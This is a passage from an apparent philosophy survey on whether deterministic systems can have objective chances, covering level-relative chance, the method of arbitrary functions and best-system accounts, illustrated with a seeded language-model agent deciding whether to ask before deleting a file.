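Glynn defends this view with an example from genetics. Suppose a gardener crosses two pea plants. Each carries one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow peas and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant, so a single copy is enough to produce them. Mendel's laws give the offspring a 3/4 chance of round peas and, independently, a 1/4 chance of green peas, so the chance of round green peas is 3/16. These laws do not depend on whether particles behave deterministically. They could still hold in a Newtonian world, where the exact state of every particle at the crossing would fix the shape and colour of the peas.

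Glynn argues that such laws are as genuine as those of physics. Mendel grew 29,000 plants, and the steady ratios he found (3:1 for one trait, 9:3:3:1 for two) support his laws just as experiments support physical laws. His laws also imply what would have happened if the gardener had crossed other plants. And they give the probability of round green peas after a crossing in general. The laws of particle motion don't give this probability, because countless arrangements of particles count as a crossing of two such plants, and those laws apply to each arrangement separately without specifying how much weight to give it.

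Glynn concludes that if the laws are objective, so are the probabilities that follow from them. He avoids a contradiction with the deterministic laws by making chance relative to a level, just as Lewis made it relative to a time. A coin can't have two different chances of heads at the same level, but it can have a 0% chance at the level of particles and a 50% chance at the level of coins. Similarly, when the file-deleting agent's draw is 0.80, its chance of asking can be 0 at the level of the hardware and 0.731 at a level that includes only the weights, prompt and settings.

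The Principal Principle then needs a level too. Glynn's version is

$$C(A \mid H \wedge L_l) = Ch_{t,l}(A)$$

where *L_l* contains only the laws of level *l*, and *Ch_{t,l}(A)* is the chance of *A* at time *t* and level *l*. Knowledge of the hardware's laws is inadmissible when we ask about the agent-level chance, because it bears on the outcome without going through that chance. This blocks Schaffer's argument from credence, but at a price. Glynn grants that someone who knew the laws of every level in a deterministic world should plausibly follow the most basic ones, since they entail the outcome. So an engineer who has worked out the draw should ignore the 0.731, even if it is a real chance.

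### The answer to the argument from possibility

Schaffer argued that an event with a chance above 0 must happen in some possible world with the same history and laws. In Glynn's version, an event has a chance above 0 at a level only if it happens in some possible world with the same history and the same laws *at that level*. Mendel's laws don't exclude round green peas, so such peas can have a chance of 0.1875 even if the laws of motion exclude them.

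He gives two reasons for preferring this version. A forecaster who puts the chance of a hurricane reaching southern Florida at 35% may have no opinion about whether the laws of physics still permit it. If someone raised the question, she would not withdraw the forecast.

The other reason concerns tiny quantum chances. In a world where the peas will be round and green unless an extremely improbable quantum event occurs, Schaffer's principle allows the 0.8125 chance that Mendel's laws give to the other outcomes, because those outcomes are barely possible. If the quantum event were impossible, that chance would have to be 0. Glynn finds this incredible. The same problem arises for the file-deleting agent. Once the draw of 0.80 is in memory, a stray particle could still make the agent ask by flipping the right bit. It would be strange if the agent's 0.731 chance depended on the hardware being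 slightly unreliable.

Yet Glynn's principle has an odd consequence for the agent. It keeps the complete history fixed, including the seed, and relaxes only the laws, so in the possible world where the agent asks, the processor turns the same seed into a different draw. Developers who say that the agent might have asked usually mean that a different seed would have led it to ask. The principle captures this meaning only if the seed is also left out of the history. Glynn suggests something like this in an appendix, where he considers restricting the history to facts of a single level.

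Glynn also argues that incompatibilists can't account for how causes in a deterministic world raise the chance of their effects, as causes tend to do. To say that a user's warning raised the chance that the agent would ask, for example, we must compare the chance of asking given the warning with the chance of asking given no warning. The usual formula for the latter divides by the chance of no warning. If all chances in a deterministic world are 0 or 1, the chance of no warning was 0 because the warning occurred. The chance of asking given no warning is then undefined, so no cause in such a world ever raises the chance of anything. However, this argument depends on the usual formula for conditional probability, and Glynn is rather convinced by criticisms of that formula.

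### Histories that branch

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, give the view a mathematical form that appropriately leaves out the seed. They represent a system by a set *S* of possible states and a set Ω of the histories that the laws permit, where a history assigns a state to every time. A history is deterministic if, at every time, its course so far has only one continuation in Ω. If at some time it has more than one, the history branches.

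Coarse-graining produces a higher-level description by grouping many detailed states into one. For example, many different arrangements of molecules count as liquid water. A function σ maps each detailed state to its group, and applying σ at every time turns a detailed history into a higher-level history. Any difference at the higher level requires a difference in the details, but the details can differ within the same group.

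Suppose four of a machine's detailed states count as "deliberating". The program takes three of them to states that count as "asks" and one to a state that counts as "deletes".

| Detailed state now | Detailed state next | Agent-level history |
|---|---|---|
| *d*₁ | *a*₁ | deliberating, asks |
| *d*₂ | *a*₂ | deliberating, asks |
| *d*₃ | *a*₃ | deliberating, asks |
| *d*₄ | *b*₁ | deliberating, deletes |

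Every detailed state has exactly one successor, so the machine is deterministic. At the agent level, only two histories remain, and they begin the same way but end differently, so the agent-level description is indeterministic. This indeterminism comes only from how the states are grouped. If we divided "deliberating" into "about to ask" (the first three states) and "about to delete" (the fourth), each agent-level state would have only one continuation.

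It is tempting to add that the agent asks with probability 0.75, but the grouping does not imply that. We also need weights for the four states:

$$P(\text{asks} \mid \text{deliberating}) = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4}$$

If the four states have equal weights, the probability of asking is 0.75. If the fourth state has seven times the weight of each of the others, the probability is 0.3. Counting states does not determine the probability either, because the count depends on how finely we describe them. If a more detailed description splits *d*₄ into three states and leaves the others whole, three of the six states lead to asking, which gives 0.5.

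Likewise, the language model's figure of 0.731 depends on an even spread of draws as well as on the grouping.

In List and Pivato's example, a system's state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, a number *s* up to one half becomes 2*s*, and a larger one becomes 2 − 2*s*. At the higher level, the state is A if the number is in the lower half and B if it is in the upper half. A system that starts at 1/7 moves to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and so on, so its sequence of letters begins A, A, B, B, A. Every sequence of As and Bs has a starting point that produces it, so either letter can always come next. The starting points for any given sequence of *t* letters fill an interval of length 1/2ᵗ, so if we weight starting points by length, the letters behave exactly like tosses of a fair coin.

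List and Pivato call this weighting natural because it treats A and B alike, but they acknowledge that many other non-trivial weightings would also meet the requirements for chance. They need only one such weighting, because their claim is that objective chance at a higher level is possible.

A slightly finer grouping removed the branching in the four-state machine, but it doesn't here. Even if we divide the line into quarters, eighths or any other finite number of pieces, the higher-level histories still branch, because the distance between two nearby numbers typically doubles at each step until they end up in different pieces. A digital computer is more like the four-state machine because it has finitely many states. A complete description of its running state is thus one of the available groupings, and under that description an isolated computer that works as designed never branches. An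 agent's chances therefore depend on our using a coarser description, and we need a reason to use one.

### Why the probability is supposed to be more than ignorance

List and Pivato agree with Schaffer that a deterministic history rules out non-trivial chance. They accept his requirements for chance, but replace the causal one with the idea that causes raise the chance of their effects. However, they apply the requirements to each level separately. A probability for the agent's actions has to fit the history, laws and possibilities at the agent level. If that history branches, non-trivial probabilities can meet these requirements.

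They also propose a test for whether a probability reflects only ignorance. A probability is purely epistemic if it becomes 0 or 1 given the complete history up to now, at the level in question. Someone halfway through a recording of an old football match may give her team a 2/3 probability of winning, but a full history of football would already contain that result, though not the result of tomorrow's match.

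Suppose a user wonders whether the agent asked before it deleted a file. Her uncertainty is purely epistemic, because the agent-level record contains the answer and she only has to read the log. But if she wonders whether the agent will ask before deleting a file it has not yet reached, the complete agent-level record doesn't settle the question. Given the weights, the prompt, the settings and everything the agent has done, the probability that it will ask is still 0.731.

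An engineer will object that knowing the seed would help predict whether the system asks. List and Pivato reply that the agent-level probability function covers only agent-level events. The seed isn't one of them, so the function has no value for "asks, given this seed". In their view, looking for that value is a category mistake because it mixes two levels. They add that opponents who call every higher-level probability epistemic can no longer distinguish the case of the unread log from that of the future file. That doesn't seem to follow, because an opponent can say that the user is ignorant in both cases, but that agent-level information would remove her ignorance in one and only hardware-level information would remove it in the other.

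Eagle's argument from settled outcomes can be answered similarly. For List and Pivato, an event is settled when the history so far leaves no alternative among the possible histories, so whether an event is settled also depends on the level. Once the draw of 0.80 is in memory, the agent's deletion of the file is settled at the hardware level but not at the agent level. This reply is consistent, but it implies that there is no answer to whether the deletion is settled without specifying a level.

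The model explains why the agent with the physical source and the agent with the recording are so alike. List and Pivato prove that any indeterministic system can arise by coarse-graining from a deterministic one. Let each detailed state consist of a book, which contains the whole higher-level history, and a clock, which shows how far the history has got. The book never changes and the clock advances predictably, so the lower level is deterministic. A recording of random numbers closely resembles such a book. The laws would have permitted a different recording, so the agent-level histories still branch, and both agents can have an agent-level chance of 0.8.

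The reverse construction is just as easy. If every state of a deterministic system is paired with a random coin toss that affects nothing else, the combined system is indeterministic. Levels could alternate between deterministic and indeterministic without end, and then it would make no sense to ask whether the system itself was deterministic. These possibilities are purely mathematical, as List and Pivato stress, but they show that we can never infer whether one level is deterministic from whether another is.

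### Alternatives for an artificial agent

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) applies the distinction between levels to AI and sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. It must also have causal control, so that those states make the difference to what it does. Roughly, the agent would not have performed the action without the intention, and would have performed it in similar circumstances with the intention.

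The second condition seems to exclude any system that runs on deterministic algorithms. List answers that an action is possible for an agent if the agent's macro-state, which includes its beliefs, goals and options, allows it, even if the state of every logic gate rules it out. To explain why someone voted for a party, a political scientist assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, weighed them and picked one, without first checking whether the voter's neurons are deterministic. List argues that if we explain an AI system's behaviour in the same way, we attribute alternatives to it as well.

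List also doesn't require the system to be unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol, and friends who know this can predict that he will order something else at a restaurant, but the order is still his choice. Similarly, an agent that asks before every deletion could still have the option of deleting without asking. So List's conditions don't imply that an agent has a non-trivial propensity, because they concern which actions are open to it, not how probable each one is.

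List attributes choice to a system only where the agential explanation is better than its rivals. A chess computer doesn't qualify. It seems to choose the move that its objective function ranks highest, but we can explain it equally well as a rule that takes each position to the next. The same is true of a thermostat. List thinks the agential explanation could be better for an AI system too complex to explain in any other practical way. His standard has shifted a little, since in 2024 he asked whether the agential view of a system was "explanatorily indispensable", and in 2025 he asked only for good explanatory reasons. The philosopher Frank Martela has since argued that generative AI already meets all three conditions, according to Neuroscience News.

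Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, objects that agent-level possibilities don't address the traditional problem of free will and that determinism remains a worry. The traditional question is whether an agent could have acted otherwise with all the facts as they were, but List holds only some of those facts fixed in his answer.

### Where the weights come from

In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2020) tries to show that determinism at the physical level excludes alternatives at the agent level. He builds a model with three possible physical states, each with a fixed future, and gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third states realise the same agent-level state but later lead to different ones. Given that shared state, the two outcomes have probabilities of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the agent-level history branches,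 as List says.

Gebharter then asks what the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 represent. He argues that spreading probability over several initial states makes sense only if we want to know whether an agent that doesn't know its own physical state can *feel* free, whereas List wants to show that the agent can *be* free. If we instead give probability 1 to the state the system is actually in, every later probability in the model is 0 or 1, and the branching disappears.

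List has a good reply about possibility. In Gebharter's model a history is possible if its probability is above 0, whereas in List's it is possible if the laws permit it. The laws permit all three initial states, whichever one is actual, so the branching doesn't depend on probabilities. But a defender of agent-level chance must also account for the figure 0.375, which depends on the weights, as 0.75 did in the four-state machine. If the weights only express ignorance of the physical state, then so does the figure, and the level view by itself provides no other source for the weights.

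Another objection challenges the claim that combining levels is a category mistake. List and Pivato group the detailed states first and then form events from the groups. One could instead keep the detailed histories and coarsen only the events, replacing each event with a wider one that includes it. For example, "the seed is 4,127" might become "the generator has some seed". Detailed and coarse events would then belong to the same collection, so the probability that the agent asks given its actual seed would exist again, and it would be 0 or 1. The argument for emergent chance would then fail.

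Developers have good reason to compare coarse probabilities with more detailed ones. Suppose that when the prompt contains a warning, an agent asks about 72 of 90 system files and 1 of 10 temporary files. Without the warning, it asks about 9 of 10 system files and 18 of 90 temporary files. The warning seems to help, because the agent asks about 73 of 100 files with it and 27 of 100 without it, even though the agent asks less often about both system files (80% against 90%) and temporary files (10% against 20%). This is Simpson's paradox, and a developer can notice it only by making such a comparison.

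List and Pivato can accept the comparison. They note that their higher-level events correspond exactly to some of the lower-level ones, so translation is always possible in principle. They can still deny that a probability given the seed is an *agent-level* chance, but that claim is much weaker than the charge of a category mistake suggests, and it doesn't settle which of the two probabilities a developer should act on.

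### Which description is the agent's

One might still suspect that choosing a level only records what an observer leaves out. For example, a calculator's user may have entered either 7 × 8 or 7 × 9. If we group both states as "about to multiply 7 by something", the next state can be 56 or 63, and the complete history at that level doesn't determine which, but nobody would conclude that the calculator has a propensity to answer 56.

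List and Pivato reply that chance at a level does not depend on why we use the level. Even if we used it only because of our limitations, some probabilities would still satisfy the requirements at that level and others would not. They claim only that these are objective chances relative to the level. They also concede that such chances would be an idle curiosity if we could easily do without the level, so it matters whether the description is useful. Describing a drop of dye in a water tank by its density is useful, for example, because the density follows a simple equation while the path of each particle is hopelessly complicated. The calculator's coarse description has no comparable use, because the user can look at what she entered.

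There are at least two serious candidates for the agent-level description of a language model. One specifies the weights, exact prompt and settings but leaves out the random draw. It gives the file-deleting agent a 0.731 probability of asking, and it predicts well how often the agent will ask over many fresh seeds. But it does not mention beliefs or goals, and simply maps texts to distributions, much as the chess computer's rule maps positions to positions.

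The other candidate is a description of what the agent represents and pursues, such as "believes that the file is a backup and wants to free up space". List's view depends on this level. He looks for control variables, meaning quantities whose changes systematically change the outcome, and expects to find them among the representations and goals of at least some systems. Whether language models have stable states of this kind is largely an empirical question. As evidence that they might, he cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times.

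The two descriptions can give different probabilities. Many prompts could put the agent in the same state of belief and desire, and their scores might differ. If the score for asking is higher than the score for deleting by 1 point on one wording, 0.5 on another and 2 on a third, the softmax probabilities of asking at temperature 1 are 0.731, 0.622 and 0.881. The agent-level state then has no single probability of asking until someone weights the wordings as well as the draws. We can't always settle such cases by moving to a finer or coarser level, because List and Pivato's levels don't all fall in a single order. For example, a description that includes the seed but not the wording is neither finer nor coarser than one that includes the wording but not the seed.

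So a developer who says that "the agent" has a 73% propensity to ask may be applying a number from one level to an agent described at another. She could check this by rewording the prompt in ways that should not change what the agent believes or wants. If the probability stayed close to 0.73, it would describe the agent at the level of its beliefs and goals. If it varied as much as in the example, 0.731 would describe only one text.

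## The view that deterministic dynamics or patterns of events ground chance

In a deterministic machine, the 0.731 depends on how much weight each seed gets, and a description of the agent that leaves out its seed doesn't include those weights. Some philosophers look for the weights in a system's dynamics, the rules by which its states change. Others look for them in the pattern formed by everything that ever happens. Both kinds of fact can exist in a deterministic world.

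### How a wheel evens out its starting speeds

The dynamical approach grew out of the method of arbitrary functions, a mathematical technique that Henri Poincaré presented in an 1896 book. According to *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), Johannes von Kries had laid its foundations at least ten years earlier. Poincaré's best-known example is a wheel with a fixed pointer and alternating red and black sections. Someone spins the wheel, friction slows it down, and the starting speed alone determines the colour it stops on.

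Suppose the starting speed *v* lies between 0 and 1, and equal bands of this range lead alternately to red and black, with red first. Suppose also that the speeds have probability density 2*v*, so fast spins are more likely than slow ones. The probability of a speed between *a* and *b* is then *b*² − *a*².

If there are two bands, speeds below 0.5 lead to red, so the probability of red is 0.25. If there are ten, the five red bands have probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.17, which add up to 0.45. For any even number *n* of bands,

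$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2n}$$

Each red band has a slightly more probable black band to its right, so black has an overall advantage, which shrinks as the bands get narrower. If slow spins are more likely instead, with a density of 2 − 2*v*, red has the advantage, and it shrinks in the same way.

| Number of bands | Probability of red if fast spins are more likely | Probability of red if slow spins are more likely |
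|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

If two gamblers hold these opposite opinions about the speeds, their probabilities for red differ by 50 percentage points on the coarsest wheel but by only one point on the finest.

On a real roulette wheel, each band of starting speeds that gives a single colour is narrow. Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* describes a wheel with 36 pockets of 10 degrees each, which slows at a constant rate *δ*. If it starts at speed *V*, it turns through *V*²/2*δ* degrees before it stops. A wheel that starts at 720 degrees per second and loses 72 degrees per second every second makes exactly ten turns. Starting at 721 degrees per second takes it one pocket further, to the other colour. If the croupier's starting speeds vary by 5%, the stopping points spread over about 37 pockets.

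Strevens (2011), in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, names the two conditions that produce this result. The first is that the wheel's dynamics are microconstant, meaning that the same proportion of speeds leads to red within any small range wide enough to cover several bands. He calls this proportion the strike ratio. It is 1/2 here, and it would be 1/3 if a third of the sections were red. The second is that the distribution of speeds is macroperiodic, meaning that it is nearly flat across any such range. When both conditions hold, the probability of red is close to the strike ratio.

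Studying the dynamics can also correct a guess based on symmetry. Diaconis and colleagues, whom Gallow cites, analyzed coin tossing and found that a coin has about a 51% chance of landing with the same side up as when it started.

### Where the starting distribution comes from

Distributions that aren't macroperiodic are easy to find. Even with 100 bands, red is certain if all the probability lies on the red ones. Poincaré responded by considering the limit as the number of bands goes to infinity. As Butterfield explains in *Less is Different* (2011), the probability of red then tends to 1/2, whatever the details of the spin. Eberhard Hopf proved a similar result in 1934 for friction going to zero, and others have proved one for speed going to infinity.

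Strevens doubts that the limit as spin speed increases has much to do with real wheels, because people spin them at modest speeds. Gallow points out that near the speed of light, air molecules would fuse with the wheel's surface and the explosion would vaporise the wheel and pointer, so the spin would produce neither colour.

Something else has to rule out the spiky distributions. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), one must justify the shape of the starting distribution using facts that are not themselves probabilities. Otherwise, the method only explains probabilities by other probabilities. An incompatibilist could accept all the mathematics and still insist that in a deterministic world, the actual starting speed has a chance of 1 and every other speed has a chance of 0.

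Strevens replaces the starting distribution with facts about frequencies. On his initial definition, red has a deterministic probability equal to the strike ratio if the dynamics are microconstant and the actual starting speeds are macroperiodically distributed in nearly all long series of spins on wheels of that kind. A long series might be all the spins one person makes in a lifetime. One could check the condition on speeds by counting how many fall into each narrow interval and seeing whether the counts change smoothly from one interval to the next. This check uses no probabilities. The frequencies only need to be smooth, because the strike ratio determines the probability of red.

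Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, instead develops the statistician Leonard Savage's suggestion that people with very different opinions about the speed may almost agree about the colour. For Myrvold, the starting distributions are reasonable credences about the speed, which the wheel's dynamics turn into credences about the colour. He claims that all reasonable credences about the speed lead to about 1/2. He calls the result an epistemic chance and, according to *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020), regards it as a hybrid of physics and reasonable belief. The two gamblers need only assume that very similar speeds are about equally probable for the wheel's construction to bring their credences about the colour to about 1/2.

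Gallow thinks that this account needs a repair. If you have good evidence that the next spin will land on black, you can reasonably put most of your credence on speeds that lead to black. Your credence in black then rises, but the chance of black stays the same. He therefore uses only initial credences, which are those that would be reasonable before one had any evidence at all:

$$Ch_{\varphi}(O = o) = f\big(\varphi^{-1}[O = o] \mid \varphi\big)$$

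Here *φ* is a correct, microconstant rule that takes starting conditions to an outcome *O*, *φ*⁻¹[*O* = *o*] is the set of starting conditions that lead to outcome *o*, and *f* is a reasonable initial credence function, conditional on the rule being correct. To exclude spiky distributions, Gallow needs only the norm that nobody should strongly favour one possibility over a very similar one without evidence that distinguishes them. This norm allows both gamblers' opinions and doesn't require all speeds to be equally probable.

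With some further assumptions about rational credence, Gallow derives a version of the Principal Principle. He counts evidence as inadmissible if, for someone who already knows the dynamics and the chance, it would change a reasonable initial credence in the outcome. Information that the wheel's starting speed was between 4.15 and 4.16 metres per second is therefore inadmissible, even though it is about the past. The agent's seed is inadmissible by the same standard, and the chance of asking stays at 0.731 even for an engineer who has read the seed.

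This gives compatibilists a reply to Schaffer's argument from credence that doesn't depend on levels of description. Schaffer followed Lewis in treating facts about the past as admissible, so an incompatibilist can object that Gallow's chances aren't what Lewis meant by "chance". Gallow says he has no quarrel with an incompatibilist who accepts all his claims but calls them claims about "epistemic probability".

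### The agent's generator as a wheel

A pseudo-random generator spreads out seeds much as the wheel spreads out speeds. A very simple generator might take a seed between 0 and 1, multiply it by 1,000 and keep only the part after the decimal point. A seed of 0.3527 becomes 352.7, which gives a draw of 0.70, so the file-deleting agent asks. A seed of 0.3528 gives a draw of 0.80, so it deletes the file.

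The seeds fall into 1,000 equal stretches, and the first 73.1% of each stretch leads to asking. The strike ratio is therefore the same as the softmax probability. If high seeds are more likely than low ones, with the same density of 2*v* as the speeds in the first example, and the generator multiplies by *N*, then

$$P(\text{ask}) = 0.731 - \frac{0.731 \times 0.269}{N}$$

This comes to 0.711 if *N* is 10 and 0.7308 if *N* is 1,000.

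The same mechanism explains why almost any seed would have led the learning agent with the generator to ask in about 8,000 of 10,000 decisions. The agent's learned strengths divide every small range of seeds in the ratio of 4 to 1. If further training changed the strengths, the ratio would change too, even if nobody noticed. Similarly, Gallow remarks that a casino using a loaded die can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew it was loaded.

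A steady rate over many runs also requires the runs to be roughly independent. Strevens shows that they will be if the starting conditions of successive trials, taken together, have a smooth distribution. Runs of the simple generator don't always meet this condition. If each seed is exactly 0.0001 higher than the last, the draw goes up by 0.1 each time. The agent then repeatedly asks eight times in a row and deletes twice, so it asks in 80% of runs instead of 73.1%. Better generators scramble the seed more thoroughly, so that neighbouring seeds give unrelated draws.

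Seeds raise a further difficulty that speeds don't. Whether a distribution counts as smooth depends on how one measures the starting conditions. If someone renumbers the seeds so that all those that lead to asking come first, a smooth density of 2*v* over the new numbers gives asking a probability of 0.731², or about 0.534. Gallow answers the general form of this worry by saying that correct dynamical rules use natural quantities such as position and velocity. But a seed is only a label. The time provides a natural order if the software takes the seed from the computer's clock, but there may be no physical quantity that provides one if a developer types it in. She may well type 42 every time, and a series of runs that all use 42 violates Strevens's condition. Whether the agent then lacks a 0.731 chance of asking depends on which systems count as the same kind, since other people's copies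 may be running on many different seeds.

Under greedy decoding on one fixed prompt, the software selects asking without a random draw, so every seed leads to that action and the strike ratio for asking is 1. The method of arbitrary functions therefore gives only a trivial probability, although one can still calculate a softmax value of 0.731 from the scores. Varying the prompt would give a rate of asking across situations, but identifying the propensity with that rate is a different account of what a propensity is.

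Even when there is a spread, a single run can have more than one chance of this kind. Gallow describes a slot machine that pays out when its generator produces a number between 0.222 and 0.223. The owners picked six possible seeds at random and rolled a die to decide which one to use. Only one of the six leads to a payout on the 300th pull. The probability of that payout is about 1/1000 under a smooth distribution over all seeds, but 1/6 under a smooth distribution over ways of rolling the die.

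Gallow accepts both 1/6 and 1/1000 as chances, each relative to its own dynamical rule. Someone who knows all the details should still bet using 1/6, because information about how the die selects the seed is inadmissible for the chance of 1/1000. If there were 6,000 such machines, they should expect about 1,000 to pay out, not six. Evaluators who reuse a few stored seeds are in a similar position. If a die selects one of six seeds and only two of them lead the agent to ask, evaluators should expect it to ask in about a third of runs, even if its softmax probability of asking is 0.731.

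### Whether the dynamics make the probability objective

De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that the method can't provide the objective probabilities that its philosophical supporters want. The method is a theorem that takes a probability function over starting conditions and calculates the probabilities of sets of those conditions. The result is a frequency if the function describes frequencies of speeds, and a credence if it describes someone's credences, so the interpretation always comes from outside the theorem. If the reference class contains only a single spin of a wheel, the function puts all its weight on the actual speed of that spin, and the probability of landing on red is 0 or 1.

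De Canson also denies that dynamics have any special role. Suppose an urn contains six numbered balls, and the odd ones are white. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in drawing each of balls 1, 3 and 5 should have a credence of 0.3 in drawing a white ball, though nothing in the urn moves or changes. All that matters is that several detailed possibilities lead to one broader outcome. Likewise, a long printed table listing a draw for every seed could replace the agent's generator. If the draws were well mixed, every smooth distribution over seeds would still give a figure close to 0.731.

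The figure hardly changes when opinions about the seeds do, but de Canson argues that this stability is not a kind of objectivity, since the behaviour of a chaotic system is objective even though it depends very sensitively on how the system starts.

Strevens can accept much of this criticism. He agrees that the dynamics are not enough on their own, so he adds the frequencies, which are as much a part of the world as the wheel is. De Canson denies that the dynamics make the resulting probabilities objective, but doesn't deny that they may be objective. The theorem is still useful to a developer, because people can agree on 0.731 without first agreeing on a distribution over seeds. But they must agree that the distribution is smooth, which the theorem can't establish.

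### Chances as part of the best summary of events

Anyone who makes predictions from a deterministic theory has to decide how to weight the possible states of the world, even when no wheel or random number generator is involved. The laws take each exact state to the next, but nobody knows the exact state. To form an expectation about the agent without knowing its seed, an engineer needs a measure, which is a rule that assigns a weight to each set of possible states. She also needs a measure to test her description of the program, because without one even 10,000 deletions in 10,000 runs would not be evidence against a deletion probability of 0.731.

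Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, repeats her earlier conclusion that probabilities are indispensable for expectation, confirmation and explanation whenever our knowledge of the world's detailed state is limited. She regards the measure as objective, in that it is distinct from its user's credences and ought to guide them. It gives general probabilities, such as the probability that a system picked at random from those in condition *B* is in condition *A* or on its way there. The agent's probability of 0.731 and its probability of 0 given the seed are both general probabilities.

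She says it is far from trivial to work out which general probability determines the probability of a particular event. The need for a measure also doesn't show that the world contains one, since gamblers need weights to bet, even if those weights are only their own opinions.

The best-system account is meant to explain what makes one measure correct. Many sets of axioms could summarise a complete record of all particular events, past and future, but a short set may leave out much of the information that a very long one includes. According to Lewis's theory, the laws of nature belong to the summary that best combines simplicity with information, and chances are the probabilities that this summary assigns.

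Bradley reports how David Albert and Barry Loewer apply this to a world of Newtonian particles. Their best summary of that world contains the deterministic laws of motion, a statement that the universe began in a highly ordered state, and a probability distribution over the exact states that fit this description. Chen (2020), in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, calls the two additions to the laws of motion the Past Hypothesis and the Statistical Postulate, which spreads the probability evenly over those exact states. A list of every particle's position would be more informative but far too long. The distribution can be stated in one line and, according to Albert, in principle settles every question about what is likely.

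Schaffer argues that the history and laws of a deterministic world entail only chances of 0 and 1. One reply is that if the probability distribution is one of the laws, the history and laws entail other chances too.

Frigg and Hoefer (2010), in *Determinism and chance from a Humean perspective*, discuss coins and dice, which seem to be both chancy and deterministic. As Bradley summarises their account, an objective chance is given by a function that obeys the axioms of probability, guides credence in the right way and depends suitably on the pattern of actual events. Hoefer (2016), in *Objective chance*, thinks that chance claims have a clear meaning if they rest on deterministic physics, but he can find no clear content in the claim that some chances are primitive features of the world.

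Suppose the file-deleting agent faces the same prompt a million times at temperature 1, with fresh seeds, and asks in 731,400 of the runs. The statement that it asks with probability 0.731, independently each time, is much shorter than a list of the million actions and fits the record well, so on this account 0.731 is a good candidate for the chance of asking. Under greedy decoding, the best summary is that the agent always asks, which is simpler and leaves nothing out. The chance is therefore 1, as it is on the method of arbitrary functions.

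Bradley raises an objection about possibility, citing Eric Winsberg's complaint that the distribution covers many initial states although only one was ever actual. Bradley thinks that if a world that began in one of the other states is physically possible relative to ours, the laws aren't really deterministic, and that if it isn't possible, the chances don't seem genuine. The first inference doesn't seem to follow, because determinism requires only that worlds which agree completely at one time agree at all times. Worlds with the same deterministic laws but different initial states never agree completely, so the laws can permit both. But then the world in which the agent asks has a different past and a different seed, so anyone who defends these chances must reject Schaffer's demand for a possible world with the same past.

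### Patterns, accidents and explanation

A pattern can also be an accident. Strevens imagines a universe where people make 10,000 draws from an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls and, by a fluke, 90% of the balls they draw are red. If they had made another 500 draws, about half would probably have been red, so the 90% frequency doesn't reflect how the urn works. A theory that simply equates chance with frequency gives the wrong answer in this case, and Strevens says it is unclear what a best-system account should say.

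Its defenders can reply that their summary covers the whole world. If an agent runs only 20 times and asks in 19 of them, a special rule for that agent would complicate the summary and add little information, while a general rule about generators also covers many other programs. This reply is weaker when the unusual events make up most of the pattern. If every coin toss in history landed heads, the best summary would hardly give heads a chance of 1/2. Gallow notes that some defenders therefore accept that a chance of 1/2 rules out such a history. Lewis himself called this consequence "certainly very peculiar".

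The best-system account has a harder time with explanation. It seems natural to explain why the agent asked in 731,400 runs out of a million by citing its 0.731 chance of asking, but on this account that chance consists partly in those same runs, so the explanation seems circular. A defender can reply that any one batch of runs is a tiny part of the pattern, so the chance depends almost entirely on other events, and that showing how the batch fits a pattern found throughout the world does explain something. This reply is reasonable for a batch of runs, but it can't explain the pattern as a whole. Strevens would rather identify the probability with the physical facts that keep the pattern stable. Engineers know these facts about the agent because they can inspect the threshold and how the generator mixes the seeds.

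Loewer raises a similar objection to accounts based on credence, arguing that our ignorance of a gas's initial state can't explain how the gas behaves. Gallow agrees, and says that the dynamics alone explain the gas's behavior. On his view, facts about reasonable credence show only that the outcome was to be expected, which makes the explanation a good one. He compares this to explaining an event by laws and circumstances that entail it. The entailment makes the explanation good but doesn't help bring about the event.

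Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, keeps the explanatory role of these probabilities but doesn't call them chances. He calls them counterfactual probabilities, which are objective and whose distinctive role is to convey what would have happened in other circumstances. According to Bradley, Lyon avoids the word "chance" for much the same reason as Schaffer, which is that these probabilities can't guide someone who knows the world's history and laws. On Lyon's view, a developer could learn from the figure that if she had used other seeds, the agent would have asked in about 73% of the runs.

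## The view that the probabilities describe a predictor's uncertainty

A developer who knows which seeds the file-deleting agent will use, and has worked out the draws, has no use for the figure of 0.731. On the epistemic view, this is because the figure depends on what the predictor knows as well as on the agent. It is how strongly someone who knows the agent's weights, prompt and settings, but not its draw, should expect the agent to ask.

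People who hold this view agree with the incompatibilists that a deterministic agent's chance of asking can't be strictly between 0 and 1. They add that the 0.731 describes a predictor's uncertainty. This explanation doesn't depend on whether physics is deterministic, since a predictor can be ignorant either way.

### Ignorance of the seed

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1902 translation) argued in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, that the path of a molecule of air is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, differing only in that we don't know it. People once took comets for signs of heaven's anger. Then Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single comet and predicted its return. The comet had been just as regular before anyone could predict it. Laplace held that human choices are fixed too, because even the freest will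 can't act without a motive that determines what it does.

Laplace concluded that probability "is relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge". In his example, one of three urns contains only black balls, the other two contain only white balls, and someone is about to draw a ball from the third urn. A person who knows only this should give black a probability of 1/3. Although the balls stay in the same urns, the probability rises to 1/2 if she learns that the first urn contains white balls, and to 1 if she learns that the second does too.

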